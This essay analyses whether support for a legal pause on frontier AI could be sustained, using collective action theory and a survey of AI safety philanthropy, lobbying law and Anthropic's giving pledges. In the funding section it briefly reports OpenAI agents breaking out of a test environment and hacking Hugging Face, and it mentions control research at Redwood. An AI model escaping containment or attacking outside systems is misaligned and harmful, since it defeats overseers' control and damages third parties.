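# Is the constituency for AI safety really diffuse?

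## The collective action argument and how to test it

A pause on frontier AI would be a law against training models beyond a set level of capability. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which only a few companies can afford to build. Supporters of a pause fear that these models will cause harm on a very large scale, perhaps by escaping human control, and they want time for safety research and for governments to catch up. The companies would bear most of the cost of such a law, while nearly everyone would benefit if the fears are sound.

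Political scientists have a standard reason to be pessimistic about laws like this. An interest is concentrated when few people or organisations share it and each has enough at stake to make acting on it worthwhile. It is diffuse when it is spread over many people, each with too little at stake for acting to be worthwhile. People with a diffuse interest face a collective action problem. They do not organise, because each of them gains from the result whether or not they contribute.

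The strongest version of the argument against a pause is that even if one became law, it would not last. A frightening incident might mobilize enough people to get the law passed, but the public would then lose interest while the companies kept fighting it, because each would be losing billions of dollars a year. They could pay for lobbyists, lawyers and campaign donations for as long as the law stood. The hundreds of millions of people it protected would hardly notice, on any given day, whether it was still in force. Exemptions and weak enforcement would gradually weaken the law until it was repealed.

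The argument is much older than AI. Melnick (1998), in *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics*, quotes a 1985 version by E. Donald Elliott and colleagues, who reasoned that citizens with a small stake in clean air will each leave the work to others, while the costs of regulation fall on relatively few companies that are already fairly well organised. The passage would work equally well with "AI safety" in place of "clean air". The part about erosion goes back further, to Marver Bernstein's 1955 book *Regulating Business by Independent Commission*. Bernstein thought that most regulation came out of brief periods of political agitation. Once the agitation died down, the agency had to work without public support, and it eventually gave in to the companies it regulated. Some campaigners for AI regulation now make the same complaint, that the industry is present and organised at every stage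 of law-making and the public is not.

The collective action argument assumes that the people who want AI restricted are a scattered public. But wealthy foundations, copyright owners, actors' and writers' unions, activist networks and the neighbours of data centres already use money, time or legal rights to try to restrict AI. Each of them is a pro-restriction group, meaning any organised group that seeks binding limits on AI, whatever its reason and whether or not it wants a pause. If enough of these groups have concentrated interests, the argument's premise is false.

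### Olson's condition

The modern form of the argument comes from the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Olson argued that people with a common interest will not necessarily act on it, even if each of them would be better off if they all did. Many social scientists had assumed that this shared benefit would lead them to act. Suppose a group wants something that no member can be kept from enjoying once it exists, such as a tax cut or a favourable law. A member who pays for it bears the cost but gets only a share of the gain.

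Write V for the value of the shared good to the whole group, F for the fraction of that value that goes to one member, and C for the cost of getting it. The member's own gain is F × V. The member will pay for the good alone only if

F × V > C, or equivalently F > C / V.

Olson presumes that a group will get some of the good if at least one member meets the condition. When no member comes close to meeting it, the group will get none without some other arrangement, however much its members want the good.

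Suppose a campaign over an AI pause costs $100 million, which is the same order of magnitude as the AI industry's recent election spending. The roughly 260 million adults in the United States would each value the pause at $100, while ten companies would each gain $10 billion from defeating it. The numbers are invented, and only their proportions matter.

| | 260 million adults | Ten companies |
|---|---|---|
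| Value to each member (F × V) | $100 | $10 billion |
| Value to the whole group (V) | $26 billion | $100 billion |
| Each member's share (F) | 1 in 260 million | 1 in 10 |
| Cost of the campaign (C) | $100 million | $100 million |
| F × V divided by C | one millionth | 100 |

Any one of the companies could pay for the entire campaign and get back a hundred times what it spent. An adult who paid for it would lose almost all of the money, even though the campaign is worth $260 to adults as a group for every dollar spent.

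Making the public care more does not help much, because in Olson's model a group's total interest matters far less than the largest single stake in it. If each adult valued the pause at $10,000, their total stake would be $2.6 trillion, or 26 times the companies' stake, but each adult would still fall short of the condition by a factor of 10,000.

Real campaigns can fail, and that uncertainty widens the gap. A company with $10 billion at stake breaks even on its $100 million if the money raises the odds of victory by one percentage point. Even on the generous assumption that $100 million would guarantee victory and that the odds rise in proportion to spending, an adult's $100 gift raises them by one in a million. The gift is worth making on selfish grounds only if victory is worth at least $100 million to the giver.

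Olson gives further reasons why large groups do badly. The more members a group has, the less likely it is that a few of them will gain enough to justify acting without the rest. Finding members, bargaining over who contributes and running an office also take more money and effort as the group grows, and the group must spend much of this before it achieves anything. In what Olson calls intermediate groups, no member would contribute alone, but each would notice if another stopped contributing. Olson's model does not determine whether such groups will organise.

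The model also predicts that the concentrated side will underspend, which people tend to forget. A company that gets a tenth of the industry's gain will stop spending once an extra dollar brings the industry less than ten dollars, because the company's own share is then less than the dollar it spent. So ten companies acting separately will spend much less than their joint interest would justify. The company with the most at stake also pays more than its share, while the smaller ones benefit from its spending. Olson calls this the "exploitation" of the great by the small. This doesn't help the adults in the example, but it makes the industry's total stake a poor guide to what the industry will spend.

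### Ways round the condition

Olson accepted that some large groups do organise. His book spends several chapters on them, and they all have some source of support besides their members' wish for the shared good.

A privileged group is one in which at least one member gains enough to pay for the shared good alone. The ten companies are an example, but a privileged group need not be small. A million shareholders with one billionaire among them could qualify. In a footnote, Olson considers movements that work for a utopia. If the expected benefit is infinite, or too large to calculate, then a minute share of it, or a minute increase in its probability, could be worth an ordinary member's contribution. People who expect advanced AI to kill everyone are in something like this position, though they want to prevent a disaster rather than bring about a utopia. Olson doubted that this was the best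 way to understand such movements, and the arithmetic supports his doubt. Someone who would pay $10 million to stay alive, and who is certain that the campaign would save them, would still value it at only a tenth of its cost.

The selective incentive, a benefit only for those who join or a penalty only for those who refuse, is far more common. In many American states, a lawyer had to belong to the state bar association to practise. The American Medical Association offered doctors help in defending malpractice suits and a journal they needed for their work. A doctor who disliked the association's politics might still stay to keep these benefits.

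Lobbying then becomes a by-product of an organisation that exists for some other purpose. Olson's best case is the American Farm Bureau Federation, which grew from 163,000 members in 1933 to 1,275,000 in 1947. Its growth followed the spread of insurance companies and other businesses that tended to keep their benefits for members, rather than the popularity of the Bureau's policies. Membership seems to have risen very fast when polls and elections suggest farmers liked those policies least. Trade unions fit the same pattern. They became stable once they concentrated on bargaining with employers, and they gained political power afterwards. An organisation of this kind has staff, dues and a building before a new issue arrives, and it still has them after the public loses interest. If a law has to survive for years, these lasting resources may help it more than public enthusiasm does.

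The condition also barely applies to actions that take very little effort, such as voting or signing a petition, because many people disregard the effort. Olson compares it to the pressure of a handshake, which is real but too slight to hurt. A union member who would never pay dues voluntarily can therefore be happy to vote for a rule that makes everyone pay them. Similarly, a diffuse public can be powerful in elections even when it is absent from legislative committee meetings.

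### Who pays to start a citizen group

By the early 1980s, Washington had many environmental, consumer and civil rights groups that anyone could join and that offered members little except a cause, which was hard to square with Olson's theory. Walker (1983), in *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America*, investigated how these groups were funded. Walker took the names of national membership associations from a directory of Washington organisations, delivered questionnaires to 913 of them in 1980 and 1981, and got 564 usable replies. The survey left out trade unions and individual corporations, on the ground that membership in them is not entirely voluntary.

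Among citizen groups, which have no occupational requirement for membership, 89 per cent had received outside financial help to start, compared with 34 per cent of associations from the profit-making sector. For citizen groups founded after 1945, the most common source was gifts from individuals (68 per cent of groups), followed by foundations (39 per cent). In 1980 the average citizen group still took 43 per cent of its revenue from outside donors, foundations, government and other associations, and 36 per cent from dues. The average profit-sector group took 3 per cent from outside sources and 77 per cent from dues.

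Selective incentives could not explain these groups. Only about 15 per cent of them offered members insurance, and on average about 1 per cent of their revenue came from insurance commissions and direct services to individuals. They had patrons, meaning donors, foundations, companies or governments that pay for a group its members could not sustain. Business associations had patrons too, but they are harder to see because their money appears in the accounts as dues. In 1981 the average member of the US Chamber of Commerce paid about $265 a year, while a handful of major corporations paid more than $75,000.

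Walker could survey only groups that still existed in 1980. The 89 per cent figure therefore shows how surviving groups began, but cannot by itself show that groups without patrons fail. Walker used cases to support that claim. Students for a Democratic Society, the radical campus organisation, grew from about 150 activists in 1962 to more than 20,000 dues-paying members in 1966, with grants from the United Auto Workers union as its principal income. The union ended the grants when the group's politics moved beyond what it would accept, and the group's staff and central organisation collapsed almost immediately, despite its large dues-paying membership.

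A patron can solve the collective action problem, but only while the patron is willing to support the group. Walker also found that patrons seldom support groups whose general outlook they don't share, which gives them a quiet influence over what a group asks for.

Patrons also raise a difficulty for Olson's arithmetic. His condition compares the cost of the campaign with the payer's own gain, but a donor who acts for the sake of others can meet it without gaining anything personally. In the worked example, a pause is worth $26 billion to the 260 million adults together. A donor who gave a stranger's dollar even 0.4 per cent of the weight of their own would count that as $104 million, enough to justify paying for the whole campaign. One such donor with $100 million to spend could fund it alone, like the large member in a privileged group, even if nobody else contributed.

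Olson acknowledged that the theory was insufficient for philanthropic and religious lobbies. He also pointed out that counting a donor's satisfaction as a personal gain would make the theory fit any behaviour, so no evidence could refute it. It seems better to use what donors have paid for to establish whether they care about others, and to ask separately whether the money will last.

Small donors are a harder case. Olson held that the theory of large groups applied even to unselfish people, since no single small contribution makes a noticeable difference. But under the generous assumption above, a $100 gift that moves the odds by one in a million is worth $26,000 to the adults as a group. A donor who cares about the others and reasons by expected value should give. Only the record of actual groups can show whether people behave this way.

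### When diffuse interests win

The environmental movement is the obvious test, because Elliott and colleagues used clean air as their example. By their reasoning, national environmental groups should have been close to impossible to organise. According to Melnick, many groups did disappear after the enthusiasm of the first Earth Day in 1970, but several founded around that time prospered. Foundations such as Ford and Carnegie paid for some of the early work. As that money shrank, some groups turned to the legal fees that environmental statutes let them recover when they won in court. In the long run they relied on small gifts from large numbers of people, who were motivated by what the political scientist James Q. Wilson called purposive incentives, the satisfaction of serving a cause. Meanwhile, regulation grew stricter and more extensive, and the Environmental Protection Agency did not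 surrender to industry in the way Bernstein would have predicted.

Part of the reason was the design of the laws. Reformers in the 1960s and 1970s had read Bernstein and wrote statutes with strict deadlines, detailed rules and a right for citizens to sue. A group that could go to court did not need the public's attention every year, and its leaders could also threaten to summon it. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader labelled votes in Congress as for or against the consumer, newspapers spread the labels, and challengers used them at elections. After a few demonstrations, the threat alone was enough. Nader never organised consumers, which would have been nearly impossible. His method works because voting takes so little effort, and it needs only a small organisation to do the labelling.

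The environmental example may not carry over to AI. In 1989 about 70 per cent of Americans agreed that environmental standards could not be too high and that improvement must continue regardless of cost. Environmental protection had that much support, was taught in schools and was tied to health, scenery and recreation, so it had an easier start than limits on training AI models.

Companies also helped when the rules suited them. Melnick calls such alliances "Baptists and bootleggers", a phrase he borrows from the economist Bruce Yandle. Baptists want bars shut on Sundays for moral reasons, and bootleggers want them shut because it removes the competition. In 1977 environmentalists joined with producers and miners of high-polluting eastern coal to require expensive cleaning equipment at power plants. Melnick judges that the bootleggers are usually the junior partners. They do not start the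 policy, and they cannot keep it going for long once the Baptists' power fades. Allies with money at stake can help to hold a pause in place, but probably only if somebody in the coalition wants the pause for its own sake.

*Strength in Numbers* (Trumbull 2012) challenges Olson more radically, arguing that diffuse interests are much stronger than regulators and scholars influenced by Olson believe. Trumbull sees legitimation, which means persuading legislators that a demand serves the public, as a bigger obstacle than organisation. Activists, regulators and some part of industry form what Trumbull calls a legitimacy coalition, around a story that ties their aims to a wider good such as protection from harm. An industry that is visibly defending its own profits has trouble telling such a story, however well organised it is. Trumbull's cases include farm policy in Europe and pharmaceutical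 policy in the United States, and the weak interests won in both.

Two policy areas are too few to show how often diffuse interests win, and both involve products that people ingest. But together with the environmental record, they refute the claim that diffuse interests always lose. They also bear on which pro-restriction groups matter, because a group with a lot of money and an obvious financial motive may do well on Olson's test and badly on Trumbull's.

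### Wilson's four kinds of politics

Olson's model deals with one group at a time, while Wilson considered both those who bear a policy's costs and those who receive its benefits. Wilson classified proposed policies by whether their costs would be concentrated or diffuse, and whether their benefits would be. This gives a table with four cells, each with its own kind of politics. According to the reference site Contemporary Thinkers, Wilson developed the idea most fully in the last chapter of *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), after sending students into government agencies to test the theory that industries capture their regulators. The examples below are from a Stanford GSB teaching handout, *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* (2001).

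| | Benefits concentrated | Benefits diffuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs concentrated** | Interest-group politics (telecommunications) | Entrepreneurial politics (closing tax loopholes) |
| **Costs diffuse** | Client politics (river and harbour works) | Majoritarian politics (increases in welfare) |

The pessimistic argument places a pause in the entrepreneurial cell, where costs are concentrated and benefits are diffuse. The cell is named after the political entrepreneur, a legislator or activist who takes up the cause of unorganised people. Such policies usually fail. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a chapter of the textbook *The Political Analyst's Toolkit*, says that when only the opponents are organised, supporters can seldom pass a law or keep one. A shock such as a plane crash or a massacre may give supporters a chance. The opponents' best response is then to call for further study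 and wait for the public to lose interest.

Wilson's table also explains why a pause might not last even if it became law. A proposal to weaken it would have concentrated benefits for the companies and diffuse costs, so it would belong in the client cell, the most favourable one for anyone who wants a change. The textbook's tactics for client politics include speed and stealth, such as slipping a clause into a large spending bill where nobody will look for it. The difficulty of passing anything through Congress would give a pause some protection from repeal, but less from a regulator that grants waivers.

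If the people who benefit from restricting AI also have large individual stakes and are organised, the contest becomes one of interest-group rather than entrepreneurial politics, and so does a later attempt at repeal. The prediction changes from probable defeat to a fight whose result depends on resources and alliances. The textbook's examples are environmental protection and workplace safety. In such fights, business usually brings money and few votes, while mass-membership organisations bring votes and little money, so each side looks for partners who have what it lacks. An issue can also move back towards entrepreneurial politics, as workplace safety did when private-sector unions declined.

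Wansley (2015) argues that when powerful private interests oppose a regulation that would benefit the public, the best strategy is sometimes to recruit other private interests to fight them. The danger is that these recruits will want the rule shaped to suit themselves.

One weakness of Wilson's categories is that politics partly determines where a policy's costs and benefits fall, since organised groups arrange for benefits to come their way. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* therefore replaces "concentrated" and "diffuse" with the plainer question of whether each side is organised. A large stake makes it possible for a group to organise, but somebody still has to organise it. People with rare diseases had an enormous personal stake in subsidies for drugs that companies found unprofitable to develop, but until fairly recently they were seldom well organised. Congress acted after Representative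 Henry Waxman and others had helped them to organise.

### Two kinds of pause and five questions

Whether a group would defend a pause depends on what the pause forbids. A training-only pause is a legally enforced halt of at least five years on training models beyond a set capability. Companies could go on selling their existing models to anyone, for any lawful purpose. A pause with limits on use would also restrict how companies deploy those models. A training-only pause would satisfy someone who fears what the next generation of models might do, but it would offer much less to someone whose complaint is about what current models are doing.

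The length of the pause matters as well. Any five-year period in the United States includes at least two congressional elections and one presidential election, so the pause would have to survive legislators, and probably officials, who had no part in passing it. A burst of public alarm can get a law passed, but Bernstein's objection is about the years afterward. Answering it requires groups that will still be paying attention in the fourth year.

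Five questions, put to every group in turn, bring these points together.

1. How large is each member's stake? This is Olson's F × V, and the largest stake in the group matters more than the average. For a donor who acts on behalf of others, the stake is the value that the donor puts on other people's safety, and past giving is the best evidence of it.

2. Does a standing organisation exist? A union or trade association that its members support for other reasons can take up AI at little extra cost and is unlikely to dissolve when the subject leaves the news. A group founded for the purpose has to find its income somewhere, and Walker's survey suggests that the somewhere is usually a patron.

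3. What money or leverage does it have? Votes, strikes, lawsuits and planning objections can all impose costs on a company, and none of them requires matching the industry's budget. Leverage over one company or one building site does not always carry over to national law, though.

4. Does it want a halt or something cheaper? If a licence fee, a contract clause or a different location would satisfy the group, the industry can compare the price of that settlement with the cost of a pause. Where the settlement is cheaper, a sensible company pays it and the coalition loses a member. The groups with the most bargaining power are the ones most worth buying off.

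5. What would a pause do to the group's motive and its income? Environmental groups raised money by naming enemies, and a group whose enemy has just lost in Congress may find its supporters drifting away. A donor whose fortune includes shares in AI companies could become poorer because of the very law that the donor had paid for. A group with a grievance about existing models would keep its motive under a training-only pause, since those models would still be running, but might see little reason to spend it on defending a rule about new ones.

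## Philanthropic funders

A few very rich people pay for most of the organised work on AI safety. They resemble the donor in the worked example above, who cares enough about strangers to fund a whole campaign alone. But much of their money goes to research, US tax law keeps a lot of it out of politics, and the largest new fortunes consist of shares in the companies that a pause would hurt.

### How much they give

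The main funders gave about $550 million to AI safety in 2025. Their grant records and announcements suggest about $1.8 billion for 2026, although that estimate is probably too high.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
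| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $20 million |
| Four smaller funders | about $20 million | about $20 million |

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, mostly distributes the money of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Longview advises other wealthy donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype. Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit. The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

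Some money appears in the table twice. For example, the new fund Lightcone Commons draws on money from Moskovitz and Tallinn, and Coefficient supports one of the smaller funders. These overlaps are too small to change the totals much.

The forecasts are a bigger problem. Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Coefficient was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026 across all its causes. About half of that is a one-off $1 billion for global health charities, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. If AI safety got the other $1 billion, nothing would be left for farm animals, pandemic preparedness or housing, which Coefficient also funds. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, also warned in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that its AI giving might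 not increase dramatically in 2026, since staff might spend their time helping to start new organisations instead. If AI giving stayed at $400 million, the field's total would be about $1.2 billion.

Two other estimates are also rough. The Longview estimate doubles the $177 million that Longview seems to have directed in the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation estimate extrapolates from the grants the foundation had announced, and that total includes work on biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as model safety.

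Even the 2025 total is more than five times the $100 million cost of a campaign in the worked example. Coefficient alone supplied over 70 per cent of that total, enough to pay for four such campaigns. Measured by who funds it, AI safety is therefore about as concentrated as an interest can be.

### Research, rules and a pause

Much of this money does not directly fund efforts to restrict AI. Coefficient's funding for technical safety research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants. One of the largest was $36.6 million for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they are working against their developers. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI asked Redwood and METR, another nonprofit, to investigate.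 Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

Investigations like this can provide evidence for restrictions, and a regulator would need similar skills to enforce a limit on what models can do. But Redwood doesn't campaign for such a limit, and it needs companies to give it access, so it would be a mistake to count its grant as funding for a pause.

Other grants fund people who want rules, such as safety testing, incident disclosure or liability for harm. These rules are compatible with training ever more capable models, and many of their supporters would oppose a halt. Coefficient does not commit to either position, and describes its approach as diversified, with no single theory of how to make AI go well.

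Tallinn goes further than most donors. His published priorities include certification for data centres, committees with a veto, off-switches, and speed limits on AI development, which are close to a pause. But his fund gave only about 6 per cent of the 2025 total, and it also supports work that does not restrict AI, such as AI tools for health care. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that organised a 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause, is unusual in having both large funds of its own and a stated wish for a halt. Most groups that demonstrate and lobby for a pause have much less money.

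### What charities may spend on lobbying

US tax law makes it harder to move money from research to politics. An ordinary American charity is a 501(c)(3) organisation, named after the section of the tax code that exempts it from tax. Donors can deduct their gifts to it from their taxable income. In exchange, it may not support or oppose any candidate for office and may lobby only within limits.

A charity can choose to have its limit set by a formula. It may spend 20 per cent of the first $500,000 of its budget on lobbying, 15 per cent of the next $500,000, 10 per cent of the next $500,000 and 5 per cent of the rest, up to $1 million a year. It reaches that ceiling with a budget of $17 million:

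$100,000 + $75,000 + $50,000 + 5% × $15.5 million = $1 million.

A charity with a budget of $100 million can therefore spend no more on lobbying than one with a budget of $17 million. Charities can spend only a quarter of their allowance on urging the public to contact legislators, which is most of what a mass campaign does. If 32 charities with budgets of $17 million each had shared the 2025 money, they could have spent at most $32 million of it on lobbying.

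The law is stricter with private foundations, which usually get their money from one family or company. A foundation that spends money on lobbying owes a tax of 20 per cent on the amount, and far more if it doesn't correct the mistake. Good Ventures, through which Moskovitz and Tuna do most of their giving, is a private foundation. It can make a general grant to a charity that lobbies if it doesn't earmark the money for lobbying, but the charity must stay within its own lobbying limit.

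Donors who want to fund political work can give to a 501(c)(4), or social welfare organisation, which can lobby without limit and do some election work, but they cannot deduct these gifts. They can also give to a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. All this money has to be personal, so a million dollars from an individual can be worth more to a pause campaign than a million from a foundation. Coefficient has estimated that the opportunities it passes on to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as additional AI safety spending by Good Ventures. Legal limits are part of the reason.

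These limits would matter less once a pause was law. The tax code counts only attempts to influence legislation as lobbying, so a charity may sue an agency, comment on its draft rules or publish a balanced analysis of a bill without using up its lobbying allowance. If waivers and weak enforcement eroded a pause, ordinary charities could spend as much as they had on challenging this in court and before the regulator. The limits would apply again if they lobbied against a bill in Congress to repeal the pause.

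### Where the donors' wealth comes from

A pause would affect each donor's fortune differently. Cryptocurrency wealth has little obvious connection to AI. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute a joke cryptocurrency that its promoters had sent him unasked. The institute got about $665 million for it, more than all the funders in the table combined gave to AI safety in 2025. Buterin cannot take the money back, and a fall in AI shares would not have reduced the gift.

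But the field's worst experience with a donor also came from cryptocurrency. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the exchange FTX, became one of the largest funders of AI safety in 2022, and he and his colleagues invested about $580 million in Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. FTX collapsed that November, and Bankman-Fried later went to prison for fraud. Some people had left their jobs to start projects with the promised money.

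Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune comes mainly from Facebook, now Meta, which trains AI models but earns most of its money from advertising. A pause might hurt Meta's share price, but probably much less than it would hurt that of a company that sells only AI. The couple also invested early in Anthropic. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026), which excerpts a *New York Times* article, reports that they moved that stake, now worth billions of dollars, into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally. Their spokesman would not say which nonprofit.

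Tallinn has held both cryptocurrency and technology investments. In *Anthropic's Elevator Problem*, Weinberg calls him an early Anthropic investor. Macroscopic, under an earlier name, also invested in Anthropic in 2021.

The richest donors own little besides shares in AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation has a 26 per cent stake in OpenAI. Bradley Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, valued the stake at about $130 billion, but it would be worth about $220 billion at the $850 billion valuation investors gave the company earlier in 2026. The foundation also controls OpenAI by appointing its board. It would be strange for the foundation to campaign for a law against the company's main activity, and nothing in its grants so far suggests that it will.

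Anthropic's shares fund three separate streams of giving. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) explains how each one works. The company went public on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion.

The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million Anthropic shares, 5 per cent of the company, worth about $70 billion at the offer price. Anthropic wholly owns the fund, which is not a charity, so the limits on lobbying by charities don't apply to it. But Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) promises that none of the fund's Anthropic equity will pay for lobbying or political giving in any country. The board may add another 2 per cent of the company to the fund each time the company's value rises 50 per cent above a baseline. The fund therefore gains most when Anthropic grows fast, while a pause in AI development is meant to prevent one kind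 of growth.

Employees are the second source of funding. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a donation scheme in which the company matches the shares they pledge, three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones. By one estimate, they have pledged about $23 billion in stock, which the company would match with roughly $53 billion more at $95 a share. Some of this money will pass through donor-advised funds, which are accounts held at a charity. The donor takes the tax deduction immediately and recommends grants later, with no deadline. Because the account belongs to a charity, it cannot pay for election campaigns, and it is a poor way to pay for lobbying.

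The third stream is the founders' own pledge, which is the largest and least certain.

TNW argues that the money for scrutinising AI increasingly depends on AI share prices, so a fall in prices would shrink the budget just as the case for scrutiny grew stronger. This is more a forecast than a description, because in 2025 most of the field's money still came from Coefficient, and most of Coefficient's came from Moskovitz and Tuna's Facebook fortune. But if the Anthropic money arrives on anything like the promised scale, it will soon far exceed what they can give.

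### The founders' pledge after a crash

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity in the company. Together they hold about 1.69 billion shares, as Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, reported before the offering. At $83 a share, the pledge comes to

1.69 billion × $83 × 80% = $112 billion.

If a pause cut the share price by 80 per cent, the pledged shares would still be worth $22.4 billion. If the founders then gave away a tenth of what remained each year, the rate in a widely quoted forecast of AI philanthropy, they would give $2.2 billion in the first year. That is more than even the high estimate for all AI safety giving in 2026. If the price stayed flat after the fall, they would give about $9 billion over a five-year pause and still have $13 billion.

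An 80 per cent fall is a harsh assumption for a training-only pause, because Anthropic could keep selling its existing models. After such a fall, the company would be worth about $300 billion. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, so $300 billion would be about nine times annual sales at the first-half rate. Anthropic would also save much of its current training spending, and no rival could overtake it with a far better model. A pause that also limited use might do much more damage, because it would reduce sales.

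Even if a pause cut the founders' fortunes to a fifth of their value, what remained would still be enormous, so a pause would not destroy the fortunes that pay for its defence. But this assumes that the founders will give the money, that it will go to AI safety and that they will want the pause to continue.

In its filing with the US financial regulator, Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. They are not legally binding, and the founders have not settled when they will give or to whom. The founders may have to wait up to a year after the offering to sell most of their shares, so a pause that became law in early 2027 would lower the share price before they had given much of the money away. Together they control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters, and each can keep a say in how those votes are cast even after giving away 98 per cent of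 their shares.

Much of the money may go to causes other than AI safety. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive, explained the pledge mainly as a response to concentrated wealth. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, found anti-poverty charities and charities that study wild animal welfare preparing for a share. According to the US treasury secretary, at least one founder will give to a government savings scheme for children. Several founders and many early employees have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to wherever it does the most good. Its followers have always split their giving between AI and other causes. Coefficient, which comes from the same movement, gave about 40 per cent of its 2025 total to AI safety.

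| Share of the founders' giving that goes to AI safety | Giving a tenth each year | Giving a twentieth each year |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | $2.2 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 40 per cent | $900 million | $450 million |
| A quarter | $560 million | $280 million |
| A tenth | $220 million | $110 million |

A quarter of the founders' giving would match what the whole field received in 2025. Even a tenth would be a lot of money for a political campaign, but most of it would probably go to research, as the field's money usually does. The field may also have trouble spending the money, because only about 30 to 60 people worldwide seriously evaluate AI safety grants. In late 2025, Coefficient's technical team had only three grant investigators, who together handled over $140 million a year.

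It is also unclear whether the founders want a pause. They founded Anthropic because they think careful developers should be at the frontier. A spokesperson told Nolan (2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*) that the company wants to show that AI can be built both carefully and profitably. Some former allies have lost patience with this approach. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. Anthropic has given $40 million to a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, but safeguards that let it keep training new models fall far short of a pause.

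The donors would also lose money because of the pause. In this example, it takes $89.6 billion off the value of the pledged shares, and repeal might restore much of that. A founder who paid to defend the pause would be spending what remained of their fortune to prevent themselves from recovering what they had lost, and would have to make that choice again every year.

The founders may want the share price back up more for altruistic reasons than out of greed. They say they will give the pledged shares away, so most of the loss would fall on the causes they meant to support. Each would keep stock worth about $4 billion on average at the offer price, or $800 million after the crash, and would still be rich. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimates that the best ones save a life for roughly $5,000. At that rate, $89.6 billion would save about 18 million people. No set of charities could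 spend that much so effectively, but a founder could still use this argument for repeal in good conscience.

If a pause lowered the chance of everyone dying by a quarter of a percentage point, it would save, in expectation, about 20 million people alive today, not counting future generations. A donor who thinks the effect is at least that large should accept the loss from a pause. Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its share prospectus, so at least its founders regard the danger as real.

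Some donors have already acted as if they would accept losses from a slowdown. On the day Anthropic went public, Moskovitz said that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing." He and Tuna had given up any personal profit from their stake almost two years earlier, but the nonprofit that now holds it would lose billions in a crash, leaving less for the work it funds. Anthropic and OpenAI also pledged in September 2026 to slow the pace of AI development. Hornstein wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the effect on their share offerings was unclear. Anthropic's offering broke records two months later, so the pledge can't have cost it much.

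All this is weak evidence of how a founder would behave in the fourth year of a pause, if the share price had fallen by 80 per cent and thousands of employees and shareholders were asking for relief. Moskovitz and Tuna are more reliable, since most of their money is elsewhere and they have said publicly what they want.

### How long patrons stay

Donors may leave a field even when they have suffered no losses, as the MacArthur Foundation did in nuclear security. The foundation had funded work on nuclear weapons since the 1980s and was the field's largest private funder. From 2014 to 2020 it made 231 grants worth more than $100 million, and in some years it provided around half of all foundation money in the field. In July 2021 it announced that it would leave. It set aside about $30 million for final grants and stopped making new ones after 2023.

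In the mid-2010s, MacArthur reorganised its nuclear work as a "big bet" aimed at ending the production of highly enriched uranium and plutonium for weapons and eliminating existing stocks. Outside evaluators credited the grantees with useful work but could not see how it would achieve that goal. The foundation concluded that its money could do more elsewhere. It had not run short of money, and it didn't say that nuclear war had become less likely.

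Russia invaded Ukraine seven months after the announcement, and its president threatened to use nuclear weapons, but foundations did not rush back to the field. Longview, one of the funders in the table, started a nuclear programme and hired an experienced grantmaker from the Carnegie Corporation to run it, but nobody replaced MacArthur in full. In 2023, people in the field estimated that foundations spent only $30 million to $40 million a year on nuclear risk, about twice what MacArthur alone had given. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

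The treaty might well have lapsed anyway, since few people think research grants kept it in force. But the case shows that a cause can lose its main funder while the danger is growing, and that a funder may judge a cause by its progress rather than its importance. A pause would do badly on that test, because defending an existing law produces nothing new from year to year, and success looks the same as having had no effect.

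AI safety depends on Coefficient even more than nuclear security depended on MacArthur. Many AI safety organisations were getting about 80 per cent of their budgets from Good Ventures in early 2025. Coefficient's policy is to shift money towards whichever cause does the most good with an extra dollar. If a pause reduced the immediate danger from AI, Coefficient could therefore move money back to malaria or farm animals, unless its staff decided that the pause itself was at risk.

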